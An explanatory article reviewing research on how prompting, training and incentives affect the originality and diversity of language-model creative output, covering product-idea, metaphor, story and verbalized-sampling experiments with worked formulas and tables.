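The tip sentence also combines an offer of money with a request for novelty. Since it had no effect, neither part did much, unless the two happened to cancel out. An effect would have been harder to interpret, because either part could have caused it. The threat also used the phrase "truly novel", and its result was almost identical.

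A cleaner test would compare a request for truly novel ideas with the same request plus a tip, but there appears to be no published experiment that does this and measures pool diversity. Salinas and Morstatter's 2024 paper *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* covers tips from $1 to $1,000, and a 2025 report from Wharton covers tips and threats, but both measured accuracy. A tip could affect variety without affecting accuracy, or the reverse.

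The difference between the 2% here and the 42% in Wenger and Kenett's experiment does not isolate the effect of the other parts of their prompt, because the two experiments also pooled ideas differently. Wenger and Kenett pooled lists from seven models. Here each pool came from a single session with one model, an early version of GPT-4, with its earlier ideas in context. The human pools also differed, and the students had an advantage because their ideas came from separate people rather than from one person writing a hundred.

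### Exhortation and revision

In the product experiment, what a prompt asked for did not reliably predict its effect on diversity. "You are an AI" does not mention creativity, yet it produced a more varied list than a prompt to be Steve Jobs (0.368). A prompt to be the most boring person alive produced a list about as varied as the basic request did. This resembles the odd result for bland answers in Wenger and Kenett's study, and suggests that changes in diversity may come from details of a prompt that have little to do with originality.

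Repeated urging had no consistent effect either. Adding a statement that no two ideas were the same and that they were the most novel the world had ever seen reduced average similarity from 0.406 to 0.368 with the entrepreneur prompt. With the "extremely creative entrepreneur" prompt, the same statement raised similarity slightly, from 0.348 to 0.354. Adding a further sentence expressing confidence that the model could make the ideas very bold raised it to 0.380, which is no better than the basic request.

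Meincke and colleagues also gave GPT-4 articles on brainstorming and design thinking. Such advice might help a human team, but it did not widen the range of the model's ideas, which had similarities of 0.387 and 0.392 respectively. Telling the model how similar its existing ideas were resulted in a similarity of 0.432, the highest of any prompt in the comparison.

The prompt that nearly matched the students divided the work into steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 first wrote 100 short titles. It then checked whether the ideas were bold and different, and changed them where necessary. The instruction for this second step included the rule that no two ideas should be the same. Finally, GPT-4 wrote the descriptions.

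That rule alone can't explain the improvement, because the frightened user's plea also said that no idea should be similar to the others, yet similarity fell only from 0.377 to 0.370. The stepwise prompt more likely helped because it made the model produce a complete list before revising it. When GPT-4 wrote the second list, the first was already in its context, so it could change each title in light of the other 99.

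Some of the stepwise prompt's advantage may come from differences in the model version and in which runs were counted. The main figure for the stepwise prompt came from a later version of GPT-4 than the figure for the basic request. The researchers also left out the roughly 15% of runs in which the model labeled its ideas bold enough and skipped the revision. A user who pasted in the prompt would sometimes get the unrevised list.

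A longer comparison used the later version for both prompts and generated about 1,200 ideas in each session. The stepwise prompt stayed ahead for roughly the first 750 ideas, after which the difference became negligible. The researchers counted 13.8% of the ideas from the basic prompt as repeats, compared with 11.7% from the stepwise one.

From these rates they estimated how many different ideas each prompt could ever produce. The reasoning is like that of ecologists who estimate the number of fish in a pond by marking the ones they catch and seeing how often marked fish turn up again. If a prompt could yield $T$ equally likely ideas, then $N$ draws would contain about

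$$U = T\left(1 - e^{-N/T}\right)$$

different ones. With 1,200 draws, a repeat rate of 13.8% gives a $T$ of about 3,900, and a rate of 11.7% gives about 4,700. Meincke and colleagues' own estimates are 3,700 and 4,700. The stepwise prompt thus enlarged the supply by about a quarter, a much smaller gain than the similarity scores suggest.

The ideas are not equally likely, however. In a sample of about 1,200 from across the prompts, a collapsible laundry hamper and a portable smoothie maker each appeared 30 times. When a few ideas are this common, repeats accumulate early, so the calculation tends to underestimate the number of rare ideas. The count also depends on treating two ideas as identical whenever their similarity reaches 0.8.

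These results are from early 2024, and GPT-4 is long out of date. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, finds that newer models generate more diverse product ideas, though still less diverse than people's. Chain-of-thought prompting again increased diversity, so that effect was not limited to GPT-4.

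### Ten wordings and twelve models

The largest recent experiment on wording measures originality rather than diversity. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models for uses of a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts and sent each one to every model 100 times in December 2025, for a total of 12,000 answers. None of the prompts offered a reward. An automatic system scored each idea from 1 to 5, and each answer's score was the average of its ideas' scores.

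The study then divided the variation in these scores among its sources. For answer number $r$ from model $m$ to prompt $p$, the score is

$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \epsilon_{mpr}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model tends to lie above or below it, and $\beta_p$ is the same for the prompt. The fourth term covers prompts that suit some models better than others. The last is what still varies when the same model answers the same prompt again. Each term has a variance, and dividing it by the total gives its share:

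| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answers | 41% | 51% |
| Which prompt it receives | 36% | 4% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repetition of the same prompt | 11% | 34% |

The wording of a prompt therefore affects an answer's originality score almost as much as the choice of model does. Most of the effect came from three prompts. Telling the model "You are the most creative person on the planet" raised the average from 3.49 with the basic prompt to 3.89. Urging it to be bold, weird and clever and to think across fields from art to survival raised the average to 3.88, and warning it against generic ideas and repeated themes raised it to 3.81. Giving an example, asking for step-by-step thinking, rephrasing the request or filling it with spelling mistakes left the average between 3.46 and 3.63.

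The 36% therefore depends on these ten prompts, and a set made up only of small rewordings would have given a much lower share. The basic prompt asked for "original and creative ideas", and all the others did the same in some form, so the experiment shows the effect of pressing harder for originality but can't show the effect of first asking for it.

Step-by-step thinking did not improve originality here, although the stepwise prompt worked well for product ideas. The two prompts had different aims. Haase and colleagues asked the model to consider the bottle's physical features before listing any uses. Meincke and colleagues had the model revise a finished list to make its entries differ from each other, and they measured similarity within the list.

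The flattering "most creative person" prompt helped some models much more than others. Grok 4.1 rose from 3.52 to 4.39 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 3.50 to 4.26, while Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, rose only from 3.39 to 3.51. Gemini 3 Pro was already at 4.03 with the basic prompt and reached 4.34.

The "most creative person" prompt also shortened the lists, from about 58 ideas per answer under the basic prompt to about 20, averaged over the models. Dropping the weaker ideas would raise the average score even if the best ones stayed the same, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt that urged boldness got nearly the same score with about 55 ideas per answer. Still, a user who wants many different ideas may lose more from a list a third as long than they gain from a higher average.

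Longer descriptions tended to receive higher originality ratings, with a correlation of 0.35. Gemini 3 Pro still ranked first among the models after the researchers adjusted for length, so wordiness does not explain its lead. But this check covered only the ranking of models, so longer descriptions could still explain part of the gains from the creative prompts.

The 11% for repetition does not measure pool diversity, because 100 different lists could all score 4.0. Averaging over a whole list also hides most of the variation between single ideas. The figure is still a reason to be cautious about experiments that use one answer per prompt. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, had already cautioned that ignoring this variation can make researchers drastically over- or underestimate how creative a model is.

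Haase and colleagues measured repetition directly by counting ideas that appeared word for word more than once. 99.5% of GPT-5.1's ideas were unique strings. Gemma 3 27B reused particular phrases in 64% of its outputs. Exact matching doesn't count a reworded idea as a repeat, so it gives an upper limit on variety.

One of the ten prompts asked for each use in a single sentence, with no titles or colons, and the models complied almost perfectly. The average originality score was 3.51, practically the same as for the basic prompt, but the share of unique ideas fell by 5.9 percentage points. More than 100 answers used identical words to propose building a miniature greenhouse. Part of the fall may be superficial, because a title such as "Desktop Jungle" makes two descriptions of a greenhouse count as different.

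## Why ratings can rise while the spread stays small

The strongest prompt in Wenger and Kenett's experiment increased the models' lead over people in individual originality, yet the models' answers remained more similar to each other than the people's were. Both can happen because an individual rating depends on how far an answer is from the typical one, while pool diversity depends on how far the answers are from each other.

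### Moving the answers and spreading them out

Suppose every possible answer to a request has a place on a line, with the most typical answer at 0. For a metaphor about time, the river would be at 0, and thieves, glaciers and candles would lie further out on either side. Let an answer's originality rating be the square of its distance from 0. If the answers have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, their average rating is

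$$\mathbb{E}[x^2] = \mu^2 + \sigma^2$$

For pool diversity, take the average squared distance between two answers $x$ and $x'$ drawn independently from the same distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[(x - x')^2] = 2(\mu^2 + \sigma^2) - 2\mu^2 = 2\sigma^2$$

The mean cancels out. Moving all the answers the same distance in the same direction can therefore raise the rating without changing the diversity at all. An invented example shows how far apart the two scores can move:

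| Pool | Mean | Standard deviation | Average rating | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model by default | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model told to be original | 4 | 1 | 17 | 2 |
| People | 0 | 3 | 9 | 18 |

By default, the model stays close to the typical answer and scores lower than people on both average rating and diversity. The instruction moves its answers to around 4 but leaves them as tightly clustered as before. Its average rating is then almost twice that of people, but its diversity is still a ninth of theirs.

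The people's rating of 9 comes entirely from their spread, since their mean is 0. A model that always gave the same answer, at 3, would also have an average rating of 9. A high rating can also occur with varied answers. If answers beyond 4 in either direction stop making sense, a pool with every answer at 4 has an average rating of 16 and no diversity, while a pool split evenly between 4 and −4 has the same rating and an average squared distance of 32 between answers.

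If the positions follow a normal distribution, the default model gives a more unusual answer than a randomly chosen person about 20% of the time, and the instruction raises this to about 79%. The instructed model loses its advantage when only the most unusual answers count. Among ten answers, the most unusual one typically lies about 5.5 from the centre for both people and the model. Among a hundred, it typically lies about 8.1 from the centre for people and 6.5 for the model. A wide pool contains more extreme answers even when its average is unremarkable, which may be one reason why the best human performers still outscore models that beat the human average.

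Real originality scores use embeddings instead of positions on a line, but the same separation applies. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the vector of the prompt and $\bar{\mathbf{z}}$ the average of the $N$ answer vectors, where the prompt vector and each answer vector have length 1. The average originality $O$ and the mean pairwise distance $D$ are then

$$O = 1 - \mathbf{v} \cdot \bar{\mathbf{z}}, \qquad D = \frac{N}{N-1}\left(1 - |\bar{\mathbf{z}}|^2\right)$$

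Originality ($O$) depends on how strongly the average answer vector points toward the prompt, while diversity ($D$) depends on the length of that average, which shrinks when the answers point in different directions. If a model repeats one answer whose vector is at right angles to the prompt's, $O$ is 1 and $D$ is 0.

The two scores are partly related, however. If average originality is only 0.3, the average vector must have a length of at least 0.7, so $D$ cannot be much above 0.51 in a large pool. Unoriginal answers are therefore always somewhat alike, but original answers can be alike or varied.

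A creative prompt can therefore also raise $D$ a little just by moving the answers away from the prompt, because they then have less in common with each other. If each answer has similarity $c$ to the prompt and the rest of their content stays as similar as before, $D$ is proportional to $1 - c^2$. In Wenger and Kenett's experiment, originality rose from 0.711 to 0.754, which by this formula would increase diversity by about 2.5%. They measured an increase of 25%. The estimate is rough because it treats both scores as if they came from the same vectors, but it suggests that the strongest prompt did more than move all the answers in one direction.

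### What an instruction can change

According to the typicality-bias account, preference training raises the base model's probabilities for equally good answers to a power $\gamma$ greater than 1, which makes common answers more common. An instruction to be original changes the prompt but not $\gamma$, which is a result of training.

Suppose that with the new prompt the base model compares time to a thief, a glacier, a candle or a loan, with the same probabilities as the four coffee jokes (0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1). With a $\gamma$ of 3, the thief rises to 0.64 and the loan falls to 0.01. No reply compares time to a river any more, and a reader may find each one more original than before. But nearly two thirds of the replies now compare time to a thief. Requests for originality have typical answers too, and the exponent shifts probability toward the most typical one. GPT-4's high-scoring but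 repetitive lists on the Divergent Association Task fit this pattern.

However, a new prompt could have a broader distribution than the old one. If the instruction led the base model to give ten metaphors the same probability, the exponent would have no effect, because equal numbers stay equal when raised to the same power. The aligned model would produce all ten equally often. But if the base model gave the thief a probability of 0.7 and three other metaphors 0.1 each, a $\gamma$ of 3 would raise the thief's probability to 0.99.

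The formula therefore can't predict whether an instruction will widen or narrow the pool, or by how much. That depends on what the base model has learned about texts that follow such an instruction, and only experiments can settle it. In experiments so far, Meincke and colleagues' entrepreneur prompt made product ideas more alike, while Wenger and Kenett's strongest prompt made the models' answers more varied.

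Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, mathematically models people who compete using AI-generated content. He makes the more restrictive assumption that rewording a request or adjusting the temperature can change the probabilities of the answers but never their order. In the model, if the river is the most likely metaphor under one wording, it is the most likely under every other wording with the same intent.

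If this assumption also held for instructions to be original, ratings could hardly rise unless the spread increased too. The typical answer would have to remain the most likely, so the model could become more original on average only by giving more probability to rarer answers. A model that simply replaces the river with a thief breaks the assumption. Raghavan accepts that real models do not follow it exactly and that very detailed prompts can change the order. In the paper's tests, the order varied little between prompts but sometimes dramatically between models. An instruction to be original arguably changes the intent itself, so the assumption may not cover it.

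### What a rater can see

Ratings can also miss repetition across users. Someone who reads "time is a thief" for the first time can't tell that a thousand other users received the same metaphor, so they can't mark it down for that. An automatic score that compares an answer only with its prompt can't detect the repetition either.

A score could instead measure each answer's average squared distance from the others in the pool. In the example on the line, that score would average 2 for the model both before and after the instruction, because the average of these scores is the pool's diversity. Whether the instruction appears to work therefore depends on what the rater compares each answer with.

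*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) shows how little of a pool each rater sees. Its 600 evaluators read 293 short stories on three topics. Each evaluator rated six stories, two per topic, one at a time. If the stories were evenly divided among the topics, there were about 14,000 same-topic pairs, and each evaluator saw three of them.

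The novelty score averaged evaluators' ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. Rarity depends on how often something occurs, but evaluators could compare a story only with the few others they were shown and whatever they remembered reading elsewhere. A plot that many of the writers had used could therefore still seem rare.

### Writers who take ideas from a model

The same split appears when people write and a model supplies the ideas. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, each writer produced an eight-sentence adventure story set on the open seas, in a jungle or on another planet. One group worked alone, a second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. About 88% of the writers who had the option used it. Each topic had one fixed prompt for GPT-4, which writers couldn't add to.

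Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Ratings of usefulness, which covered how suitable the story was for young readers and how likely a publisher was to develop it, rose by 3.7% and 9.0%. But the stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. These changes are small, but the unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points.

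The likely cause is that writers stayed close to the suggestions. Their stories were about 5% more similar to GPT-4's ideas than the unaided stories were. If everyone wrote a story halfway between their own idea and one shared suggestion, the distances between stories would be half as large. The actual writers moved much less than halfway, and their suggestions varied.

Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off. A writer whose story earns a better rating with AI has a reason to keep using it, even though stories as a whole become less varied. But this argument assumes that writers find out about the better ratings. Writers given AI ideas rated their own stories no higher than unaided writers rated theirs, so they would need to learn of the benefit from readers or sales.

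The gains were largest for writers who had scored poorly on the Divergent Association Task, whose novelty ratings were up to 10.7% higher. The highest scorers gained almost nothing. The ideas helped less creative writers catch up, but there was no sign that they made the best stories better than what people could write alone.

Dong and Yakura's experiment with metaphors compares two ways of using a model. Their 644 writers described unpleasant experiences, such as a boring class or a messy room, by completing the sentences "It feels like..." and "This is because...". Some received five suggestions from GPT-4o for both the metaphor and the explanation. Others wrote their own metaphor and received suggestions only for the explanation. The table gives each metaphor's average similarity to the centroid of the others, so lower values mean a more diverse pool.

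| | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI supplies the ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI polishes the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The pools of ideas from native and non-native speakers both became less diverse when the model supplied ideas, but not measurably when it only polished the explanations. Without AI, the non-native speakers' pool was more diverse, but this difference was no longer detectable when everyone used the model's ideas. The evidence that AI ideas caused this change is weaker, because a direct test of whether the effect differed between the two groups was not significant.

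AI ideas raised native speakers' average score for novelty and surprise by 4.8 points on a 100-point scale. For non-native speakers, the increase was only 0.8 points and could easily be chance. Scores rose by 3.1 points for aptness and 3.7 points for the quality of the explanation. The non-native speakers' metaphors became more fitting but less diverse as a group, without a clear gain in individual originality.

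Polishing raised native speakers' scores for novelty and surprise by 2.9 points, with no measurable loss in the diversity of their metaphors. Although the model had not contributed to the metaphors, evaluators saw each one together with its explanation, so a better explanation may have made the metaphor itself seem more original. The explanations did become more alike in style. For non-native speakers, polishing did not significantly improve either kind of score.

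As with the stories, the weakest answers gained most. Among native speakers, AI ideas raised the score for novelty and surprise by 7.5 points at the 10th percentile and by 4.5 points at the 90th. Among non-native speakers, the score rose only in about the lowest fifth. The average can therefore rise even when the best ideas improve little or not at all.

Automatic judges could make the split look larger than it is. Dong and Yakura also had three language models rank the metaphors, and their rankings correlated only weakly with the human ratings (0.31 to 0.38). Two of the three strongly favoured metaphors based on AI ideas and ranked those with AI-polished explanations lower. The human evaluators showed no such pattern.

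Seeing AI ideas can make a group's ideas more diverse rather than less. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 800 volunteers read several example uses for an object such as a tire or a shoe and then suggested one of their own. The examples came from earlier participants, from ChatGPT, or from both. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the participants' ideas became more diverse but no more original individually.

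The studies' different comparison groups may explain this. Doshi and Hauser compared AI users with people who wrote alone. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' study, the comparison group read ideas from earlier members of the same group, which could have made their answers more alike over time. Outside ideas from ChatGPT may have interrupted that process. Whatever the cause, this second experiment shows that diversity can also rise while ratings stay the same.

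### Bonuses for people who use a model

Doshi and Hauser offered no reward for creativity, but suggested that a later study might pay or rank writers for being completely novel. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives shape how humans co-create with generative AI*, ran two experiments of this kind. In one, 200 people each wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words. In the other, 400 people each wrote a product pitch of 100 to 125 words. Half the participants in each experiment could use GPT-5 mini freely, as they would an ordinary chatbot, but had to send it at least one request. The rest wrote without AI.

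The researchers also varied the bonus for the story. They told half of the writers that they were competing against thousands of submissions and should stand out, and offered $2 to $7 for the most original quarter. They told the others that they could earn up to $2.50 for good organisation and correct writing, with no limit on how many people could receive the bonus.

For the product pitches, the originality bonus made AI users' texts more diverse on six of seven embedding measures. With one widely used embedding model, the average similarity between two pitches was 0.082 lower than among AI users with the quality bonus. Compared with people who wrote without AI under the same bonus, AI users' pitches were 0.117 more similar with the quality bonus and 0.030 more similar with the originality bonus. The originality bonus therefore offset about three quarters of the narrowing associated with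 AI use:

$$\frac{0.117 - 0.030}{0.117} \approx 0.74$$

The margin of error is 35 percentage points. Three other general-purpose embedding models gave estimates between 66% and 79%. Two models designed to capture writing style gave 8% and 28%, with even wider margins, so the bonus may have affected the content of the pitches more than their style.

The story experiment, with only 50 writers in each group, was less conclusive. Most measures moved in the same direction, but the differences were not statistically significant. The bonus offset an estimated 30% of the narrowing, but with a margin of 85 points, that estimate is too imprecise to be of much use. Across both experiments, AI users' texts were significantly more alike than those of unaided writers in 19 of 28 comparisons.

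Most of the gain in the pitch experiment came from people changing the model's text, rather than from the model producing more varied text. GPT-5 mini's first full drafts were almost equally similar in both bonus groups. The groups differed by only 0.011 at that stage, compared with 0.082 on the same measure for the final pitches. Participants paid for quality kept about 68% of the drafts' extra similarity relative to unaided writing, while those paid for originality kept about 19%.

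People offered the originality bonus also copied less from the model. In the typical pitch, 67% of their three-word sequences came from the model, compared with 87% for people offered the quality bonus. Spending more time on prompts did not seem to help much. In the story experiment, writers with the originality bonus spent up to 50% longer on prompts, without a matching increase in diversity. These comparisons were exploratory, and people who copied less may have differed from the others in other ways.

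A language model acting as judge gave somewhat lower technical scores to texts written for the originality bonus. Worse writing doesn't fully explain their extra variety, because when Jo and Raghavan compared only pitches with the same technical score, those written for originality were still more diverse.

But the experiments do not isolate the effect of money. Writers in the originality group were also told to be creative, so the comparison has the same problem as Wenger and Kenett's prompt with a prize. Every group was also offered a performance bonus. The quality bonus for pitches rewarded accurate and complete product information, which probably encouraged writers to repeat the same features. Some of the difference may therefore come from the quality bonus making pitches more alike.

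The researchers also didn't pay the bonuses as announced. Everyone who completed the task received the same bonus, $1 for the story or $0.50 for the pitch. Participants didn't know this while they wrote, so they could still respond to the advertised competition.

### Why copies of a model stay together

An announced reward can work differently on people than on copies of a model because the originality bonus was scarce, and a good story did not earn it if many other people had written something similar. Raghavan illustrates this kind of competition with the word game Scattergories, in which players name something that fits a category and begins with a given letter. They score only if nobody else gives the same answer. For a fish beginning with S, "salmon" and "snapper" are both valid, but "snapper" is safer because fewer players will think of it.

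In a simplified version of the game, suppose there are only two possible answers, worth 4 points and 1 point. If $n$ players each choose the more valuable answer with probability $p$, neither choice has an advantage when

$$4(1-p)^{n-1} = p^{n-1}$$

The left side is the expected score for the 4-point answer, and the right side is the expected score for the 1-point answer. With two players, $p$ is 0.8. With five, it falls to about 0.59 because the 4-point answer is more crowded. Two players would earn the highest combined score at $p = 0.5$, so competition spreads them out less than would be best for both. Raghavan proves more generally that stronger competition increases diversity, but still leaves it below the level that would be best for the players as a group.

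Even identical players can spread out if they choose at random with the right probabilities, but to find those probabilities they have to adjust to how often the others choose each answer. A chatbot promised a prize in its prompt gets no score afterwards and no information about the other replies, and the promise does not change its parameters.

Copies of a model that reason about the competition can also converge on a rare answer. Suppose one copy predicts that the others will probably answer "river" and chooses the rarest metaphor it can produce. The other copies have received the same prompt, so the same reasoning leads them to the same metaphor. In the example with the thief, a player who always chose the loan would match a given opponent only 1% of the time if no one else did this, but every time if the opponent did it too. The only difference between the copies is the random draw of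 tokens, and sharpening makes most draws produce the same few answers.

People have different memories, tastes and languages, so the same instruction can lead them to different ideas. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, non-native speakers who worked with the model in their own language produced the most diverse metaphors of those who used AI. But the writers chose which language to use, so the difference may reflect who made that choice rather than the language itself.

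Suppose that, on the same line, a group of writers all receive AI drafts close to 0, with a standard deviation of 1. To win an originality bonus, half move their text 4 to the left and half 4 to the right. The mean stays at 0 and the variance rises to 17, so the average rating is 17 and the average squared distance between two texts is 34. The model told to be original had the same average rating, but all its answers moved in the same direction, so the average squared distance between them stayed at 2.

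Different models fall somewhere in between. If an instruction moves the average of one model's answers to 4 and another's to −4, the average squared distance between the two models' answers rises from 2 to 66, but each model's own answers vary no more than before. This could explain some of the rise in diversity in Wenger and Kenett's pool of seven models.

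## Asking for several answers at once

When a model answers separate requests, it generates each reply without access to the other replies, so it has no way to avoid repeating them. The same is true when one user keeps regenerating a reply. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) points out that the resulting texts often cluster around one idea in slightly different words, because nothing in the sampling process discourages similarity. A list prompt asks for several different answers in one reply. Each answer joins the context before the model starts the next, so the model can avoid repeating earlier answers.

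If a model answers the same prompt $x$ in $k$ separate requests, the probability of a particular set of answers is a simple product. In a single reply to a list prompt $x'$, each answer also depends on the ones before it:

$$\text{separate: } \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(y_i \mid x) \qquad \text{list: } \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(y_i \mid x', y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

An instruction to be original changes only $x$, and it changes $x$ in the same way for every request.

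In the coffee example, the four jokes have probabilities of 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01 after preference training. Four separate requests produce 2.0 different jokes on average. A list of four jokes without repeats contains all of them, including joke D, which a separate request would produce 1% of the time.

However, asking for a list does not change which joke is likely to come first. If the model leaves out the jokes it has already told and rescales the remaining probabilities, joke A comes first in 64% of lists and appears in 94% of lists of two. Different users can therefore get nearly the same list, even though the jokes within each list vary.

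Asking for a list also doesn't guarantee as much variety as people produce. Meincke and colleagues' basic prompt already asked GPT-4 for a list of product ideas, and the model's 100 ideas were still more alike than the students' were.

### Three forms of the request

The simplest form is a request for a plain list, such as "Tell me five jokes about coffee." The model writes each joke with the request for five and the earlier jokes in its context. A researcher who needs 30 jokes sends the prompt six times. The model writes each list without access to the others, so jokes can still repeat across lists.

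In the second form, the user asks for answers one at a time, first requesting a joke about coffee and then writing "Tell me another joke about coffee" in the same conversation, as often as needed. The model generates each new joke with all the earlier ones in its context, but the first joke is an ordinary reply, so the method doesn't help a user who asks only once. NoveltyBench, which introduces a benchmark that counts distinct answers, calls this in-context regeneration and describes it as a prompting strategy that can bring out diversity. It still concludes that current models lack diversity in their output distributions.

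In the third form, verbalized sampling, the user also asks for a probability with each answer, as in "Generate five jokes about coffee with their corresponding probabilities." Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the method, provide a longer version for the system prompt, with instructions to sample five responses at random and give the text and numeric probability of each. The user can ask for samples from the whole distribution or only from its tails, meaning answers with a probability below 0.10. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowering this threshold made the answers more varied.

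The model writes the probabilities in its reply as text, just as it writes the jokes. They don't measure the token probabilities from which the model samples, and they don't have to add up to 1. Software can ignore them or use them to choose among the answers.

### What a collapsed model returns

The theory behind verbalized sampling starts from an extreme case in which preference training has sharpened a model so much that it always gives the most likely reply to a prompt. Any variety must then come from within that reply.

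The most likely reply to a request for one joke is the typical joke, so every user gets joke A. The most likely reply to a request for a list is one particular list, and picking from it at random gives each of its $k$ jokes a probability of $1/k$. A reply to verbalized sampling contains answers $y_i$ with stated probabilities $p_i$. If software then draws one answer according to those numbers, the chance of getting $y$ is

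$$P(Y = y) = \sum_{i} p_i\, \mathbb{1}[y_i = y]$$

where the last factor is 1 if $y_i$ is the answer $y$ and 0 otherwise. If the stated probabilities match those of the base model, the draws reproduce the base model's distribution, even though the model itself has only one reply to give. If each stated probability is off by at most $\varepsilon$, so is each probability in the draws. For the coffee jokes, the request for one joke gives A every time, a list of four gives each joke 25% of the time, and verbalized sampling with accurate numbers restores the original 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

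The proof shows only that such a reply can express the base model's distribution, assuming the model states the right probabilities. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a real model does this by asking Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities. They averaged the stated probabilities over ten trials and compared them with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two was 0.12, where 0 would be a perfect match. When asked directly for a state, the model kept returning a few names, such as California and Texas.

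RedPajama stands in for Claude's training data, which Anthropic does not publish. The states are also an unusually easy case, because there are only 50 and a model can name them all. Nobody has a complete list of possible coffee jokes, and a reply with five jokes can't describe a distribution over thousands.

The theory also doesn't predict that verbalized sampling will give more variety than a plain list. Drawing evenly from the four jokes gives an effective number of 4, while drawing with the base model's probabilities gives 3.3. In this example, accurate probabilities make the draws match the base model more closely but vary less. If verbalized sampling produces a more varied set than a list of the same length, the request for probabilities must have changed which answers the model wrote.

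### Gains in creative writing

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each. They generated 30 texts per prompt with every method, five at a time for the list methods. The models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and several open-weight models. Verbalized sampling was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting, measured by mean pairwise embedding distance.

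In the examples, a model asked directly for a story that begins "Without a goodbye" wrote three openings in which a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. With verbalized sampling, the three stories were about an email from a departing friend, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song. Five direct requests for a joke about cars all returned the same one, about a flat tire and a fork in the road.

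Mean distance gives list methods a good deal of credit for variety within a single reply, however. Imagine a model that returns the same five jokes in all six replies. In the pool of 30, each joke has 29 others to compare with, of which 5 are copies of itself and 24 are different. The pool's mean distance is therefore

$$\frac{24}{29} \approx 83\%$$

of the distance between two different jokes, although the pool contains only five jokes. A gain of 1.6 to 2.1 times doesn't reveal how much the replies differ from one another.

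A test with factual questions comes closer to measuring that. It used 40 questions, such as naming a US state, that each had at least 20 correct answers. It collected 100 answers per question, 20 in each reply. Verbalized sampling covered more of the correct answers than direct prompting or plain lists did, and nearly all its answers were correct.

The claim that verbalized sampling recovers about two thirds of a base model's diversity comes from a poem-writing experiment with one model family, Tulu 3. Its developers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 70B in stages and released a version from each stage.

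| Model and prompt | Diversity score | Share of the base model's |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% | 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning, direct prompt | 20.8% | 46% |
| After preference training, direct prompt | 10.8% | 24% |
| After preference training, verbalized sampling | about 30% | 67% |

The exact share is 66.8%. It counts the 23.8% that direct prompting already retained, so verbalized sampling closed about 56% of the gap between the default and the base model:

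$$\frac{66.8 - 23.8}{100 - 23.8} \approx 0.56$$

With verbalized sampling, diversity fell to about 30% after supervised fine-tuning and stayed there through preference training. With direct prompting, it fell by about 25 points during supervised fine-tuning and by another 10 points during preference training. Verbalized sampling thus reduced the loss from supervised fine-tuning to about 15 points and prevented the loss from preference training. Typicality bias could explain only the loss from preference training, which was the smaller of the two.

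The base model's score is also an uncertain target, because some of its measured variety may come from poems that go off topic or make no sense.

More capable models gained more diversity, with increases 1.5 to 2 times as large for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as for their smaller versions. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, both plain lists and basic verbalized sampling lowered the quality of the texts, though less so in the larger models. Two variants of verbalized sampling, one that has the model think step by step first and one that asks for further batches in the same conversation, raised quality in the larger models. Asking for too many answers in one reply also made them worse, so most of the experiments used five.

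Temperature and verbalized sampling can work together. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write poems at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, and verbalized sampling balanced quality and diversity better than prompting directly or asking for a plain list.

### Do the probabilities add anything?

Verbalized sampling asks for five answers as well as their probabilities, so comparing it with direct prompting is a weak test of whether the probabilities help. Comparing it with a plain list is a better test. In one study, 30 people per task rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The last column shows the list's improvement over direct prompting divided by verbalized sampling's improvement.

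| | Direct | Plain list | Verbalized sampling | Share of the gain from a plain list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 | 35% |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 | 6% |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 93% |

Asking for a plain list works almost as well as verbalized sampling for jokes but has almost no effect for stories, where the request for probabilities appears to matter. Each task had only 90 pairs across the three methods, so differences as small as 0.08 could easily be chance. The paper's headline 25.7% improvement in human ratings matches the result for poems, while ratings rose by about 12% for stories and 64% for jokes.

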